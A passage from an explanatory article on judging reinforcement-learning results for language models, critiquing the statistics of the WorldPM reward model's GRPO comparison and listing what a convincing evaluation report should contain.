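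Both policies must also be scored the same way. One of Verma's trained models beat its starting model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most likely next token and answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning mode on for both, it lost by 23.6 points. Such settings can easily differ when a new policy is compared with an old score from someone else's test.

Repeating a test with a different model checks whether the result depends on the first model. *PolicyLong* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a repeat for a method of training language models on long documents. On a long-document test, the method beat the earlier one it builds on by 1.9 points with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 3.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Because the models come from different families, the two gains together are more convincing than either alone.

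### WorldPM's RLHF result

Wang and colleagues trained two reward models with 72 billion parameters on the same in-house preference data. One started from WorldPM, and the other did not. The team then used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen group, with GRPO. Five in-house tests follow Arena Hard's method, and three tests are public. The first two columns of figures below are the published scores, and the rest follow from them:

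| Test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of the remaining headroom | Rise in the odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (in-house) | 60.06 | 62.37 | 2.31 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Code (in-house) | 56.63 | 64.51 | 7.88 | 13.9% | 18.2% | 39% |
| Open questions (in-house) | 70.32 | 71.42 | 1.10 | 1.6% | 3.7% | 5% |
| Creative writing (in-house) | 73.52 | 78.07 | 4.55 | 6.2% | 17.2% | 28% |
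| Instruction following (in-house) | 61.19 | 66.22 | 5.03 | 8.2% | 13.0% | 24% |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 | 2.07 | 2.3% | 23.2% | 33% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 | 0.06 | 0.7% | 4.2% | – |
| Alpaca Eval | 90.90 | 91.04 | 0.14 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2% |

The paper's abstract reports in-house gains of 4% to 8%, but that range covers only three of the five tests, whether the percentages are points or relative gains. If they are points, the range covers writing, instruction following and code. Mathematics and open questions gained less, and the average over all five is 4.2 points. If they are relative gains, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the range covers mathematics, writing and instruction following but leaves out the 14% gain in code.

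#### The gap between in-house and public gains

In points, the in-house gains look much larger than those on the public benchmarks, Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval, where scores rose by only 1.1 points on average. But the public scores were already above 90, which left little room to improve, so the gap does not by itself show that the in-house tests share something with the in-house preference data that inflates their scores.

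Measuring each gain as a share of the gap to a perfect score allows for this. The policy trained with WorldPM then shows its largest gain of the eight tests on Arena Hard, where it closed 23% of the gap. This measure may overcorrect, since it makes any change near the maximum look large.

The odds of winning are a middle option that fits the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a fixed improvement in quality multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The odds rose by 21% on average (geometric mean) on the in-house tests, and by 16% on Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval. Nearly all of the gap between in-house and public gains disappears on this measure, so the gap itself is not evidence that the in-house gains are exaggerated.

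A ceiling can't explain all the results, though, because Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval started at almost the same score but gained 2.07 and 0.14 points respectively. One possible explanation is that WorldPM and Arena Hard's judge both favour concise answers. This shared preference may also raise the in-house scores, in which case it would affect six of the eight tests. Given their standard errors, the difference between the two public gains could also be chance.

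#### Sampling error

Wang and colleagues give no error margins, but these can be estimated from the scores and the number of prompts. Arena Hard has 500 prompts, and Alpaca Eval's standard set has 805. The sizes of the in-house tests are unknown, so the calculation assumes 500 prompts for each. The paired figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two policies' results, within the range suggested by Zheng and colleagues' overlaps.

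| Test | Gain | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, paired | Gain ÷ paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Code | 7.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Open questions | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Instruction following | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Average of the five in-house tests | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Arena Hard | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
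| Alpaca Eval | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The gain in code is clearly distinguishable from noise. The gains in writing and instruction following pass the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but only if pairing helps as much as assumed. The gain on Arena Hard falls short of the threshold. If the in-house tests had 125 prompts each, their standard errors would double, and of the five gains, at most the one in code would be distinguishable from zero.

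MT-Bench's standard set has 80 questions with two turns each, or 160 graded answers. A rise of 0.06 is equivalent to one extra point on about ten of those answers. The Alpaca Eval gain is equivalent to one more win in 805 comparisons. Neither result is evidence of improvement or harm.

#### One pair of training runs

All eight scores rose, but the results are not independent, because every test compared the same two policies. If one policy came from a lucky training run, most of its scores would be higher. So if WorldPM had no effect, the chance of all eight rising would be greater than the 1 in 256 expected from independent results.

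Suppose half of the chance variation in each gain is specific to the test and half comes from the training runs and affects all the tests equally. The gains then have a correlation of 0.5, and the probability that all eight are positive by chance is 1/9, or 11%. If all of the variation comes from the training runs, the eight gains are always positive or negative together, and the probability is 50%.

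Variation between runs also enlarges the standard errors in the table, which cover only the choice of prompts and the answers and verdicts for them. The following limits show how small the standard deviation between training runs has to be for each gain to remain significant at the 5% level, with the same assumptions about prompts and pairing:

| Gain | Largest standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
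| Code | 2.4 points |
| Code, allowing for its being the largest of five gains | 1.5 points |
| Average of the five in-house tests | 1.4 points |
| Instruction following | 1.0 points |
| Creative writing | 0.9 points |

All of these gains would be significant if the spread were about 0.77 points, as Le and colleagues found in a reward model, but none would be at the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured. Nobody outside the Qwen group knows which figure is closer for this pipeline. Repeating each training run once would have given at least a rough estimate.

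#### Support from the best-of-64 experiments

The best-of-64 tests by Wang and colleagues also give evidence about the direction of the effect. Across two model sizes and three fine-tuning datasets, starting from WorldPM raised Arena Hard scores in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Alpaca Eval scores rose in five, by up to 3.8 points, and fell by 2.3 points in the other.

Six rises out of six would happen by chance once in 64 attempts if the comparisons were independent. They are only partly independent, because all the models of one size start from the same WorldPM run and face the same questions. But each pair involves its own fine-tuning, so these results are better evidence of repeatability than eight tests of one pair of policies. They support the claim that WorldPM helps a reward model choose responses that Arena Hard's judge prefers. They don't establish that the advantage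 survives reinforcement learning, which Malik and colleagues' PPO results showed is a separate question.

The team also fine-tuned from WorldPM checkpoints taken after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. If forum training causes the gain, more of it should generally produce a larger gain. Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers improved fairly steadily, but the scores on human preferences, Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval fluctuated considerably, so a gain of a point or two from a single run is weak evidence of a real improvement.

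#### What the paper leaves open

Wang and colleagues withhold the in-house prompts and the judge's name, and they don't report how many times they ran GRPO or give any intervals for the results. They also don't discuss whether the test prompts resemble those in the in-house preference data. They give no KL divergences, so readers can't tell whether the two policies moved equally far from the starting model. The results table omits response lengths and length-corrected scores, although the paper's own analysis shows how much length can matter. It also omits QwQ-32B's scores before this training, which would show how much RLHF achieved with each reward model.

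The comparison has one strong control, since both reward models trained on the same in-house preferences. But the WorldPM version had also trained on about 30 billion tokens of StackExchange text, most of it about programming and mathematics. Some of its advantage may come from exposure to that text rather than from learning which answers people voted for. Two more reward models could separate these explanations, one trained on the same forum pairs with the votes shuffled and the other trained on the same text by ordinary next-word prediction. If either produced the same gain in code, the votes would not be the cause.

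#### Conclusions that survive

The policy trained with WorldPM is probably better at code, as scored by the in-house judge, provided the in-house code test has several hundred prompts. It is probably also better on average across the five in-house tests. Attributing these differences to WorldPM also requires assuming that training runs vary by no more than about 1.5 points. The best-of-64 results make a positive effect more plausible but give little information about its size under GRPO.

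The results don't establish an improvement on mathematics, open questions, MT-Bench or Alpaca Eval. They also don't establish that users would prefer the new policy, because LLM judges scored all the public tests and probably the in-house ones too. The larger in-house gains don't prove overfitting, since most of the gap disappears after accounting for the ceiling.

### What a convincing report contains

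Much of what is missing from the WorldPM report would have taken almost no extra work to include. The items below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort, and the first five require no new training or scoring.

1. Every test the developer ran, including those that did not improve, with the scores of the starting policy and both trained policies. Gains are in points, and the report doesn't single out a favourable range.
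2. The number of prompts in each test, and the number of prompts on which only the new policy won and only the old one won. From these counts, anyone can calculate a paired standard error.
3. The judge's name, instructions and baseline answers, along with any connection between the judge, the preference labels and the models that wrote the training responses.
4. How many reward models, settings and checkpoints the developer tried in each arm, and which test determined the choice. The final figures come from prompts that played no part in it.
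5. The KL divergence and average response length of both policies over the course of training, with a comparison at equal KL divergence.
6. The reward models' accuracy on fresh in-house pairs, on pairs from other sources and on the policy's own responses. These figures show at which point between the preference data and the policy a gain appears or disappears.
7. Results from scorers whose biases differ: an unrelated LLM judge, checks against right answers, and careful human raters who don't know which policy wrote which answer.
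8. Several training runs per arm, with each run's score shown separately. Three are a reasonable start, and the spread among them determines whether the claim needs more. If a full-sized policy is too expensive to train repeatedly, a smaller one can give a rough idea of the noise.
9. Control runs that remove the supposed cause but keep everything else, such as shuffled labels, matched random data or a random reward.
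10. A repeat with a different starting policy, ideally by another team.

Before training begins, the developer should also write down the main claim, the deciding test and the smallest gain worth reporting. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for their reinforcement-learning experiment. One of their measures, how often the model obeys an instruction to think in English, rose by 9.1 points, and they reported that this fell short of the target they had set in advance.
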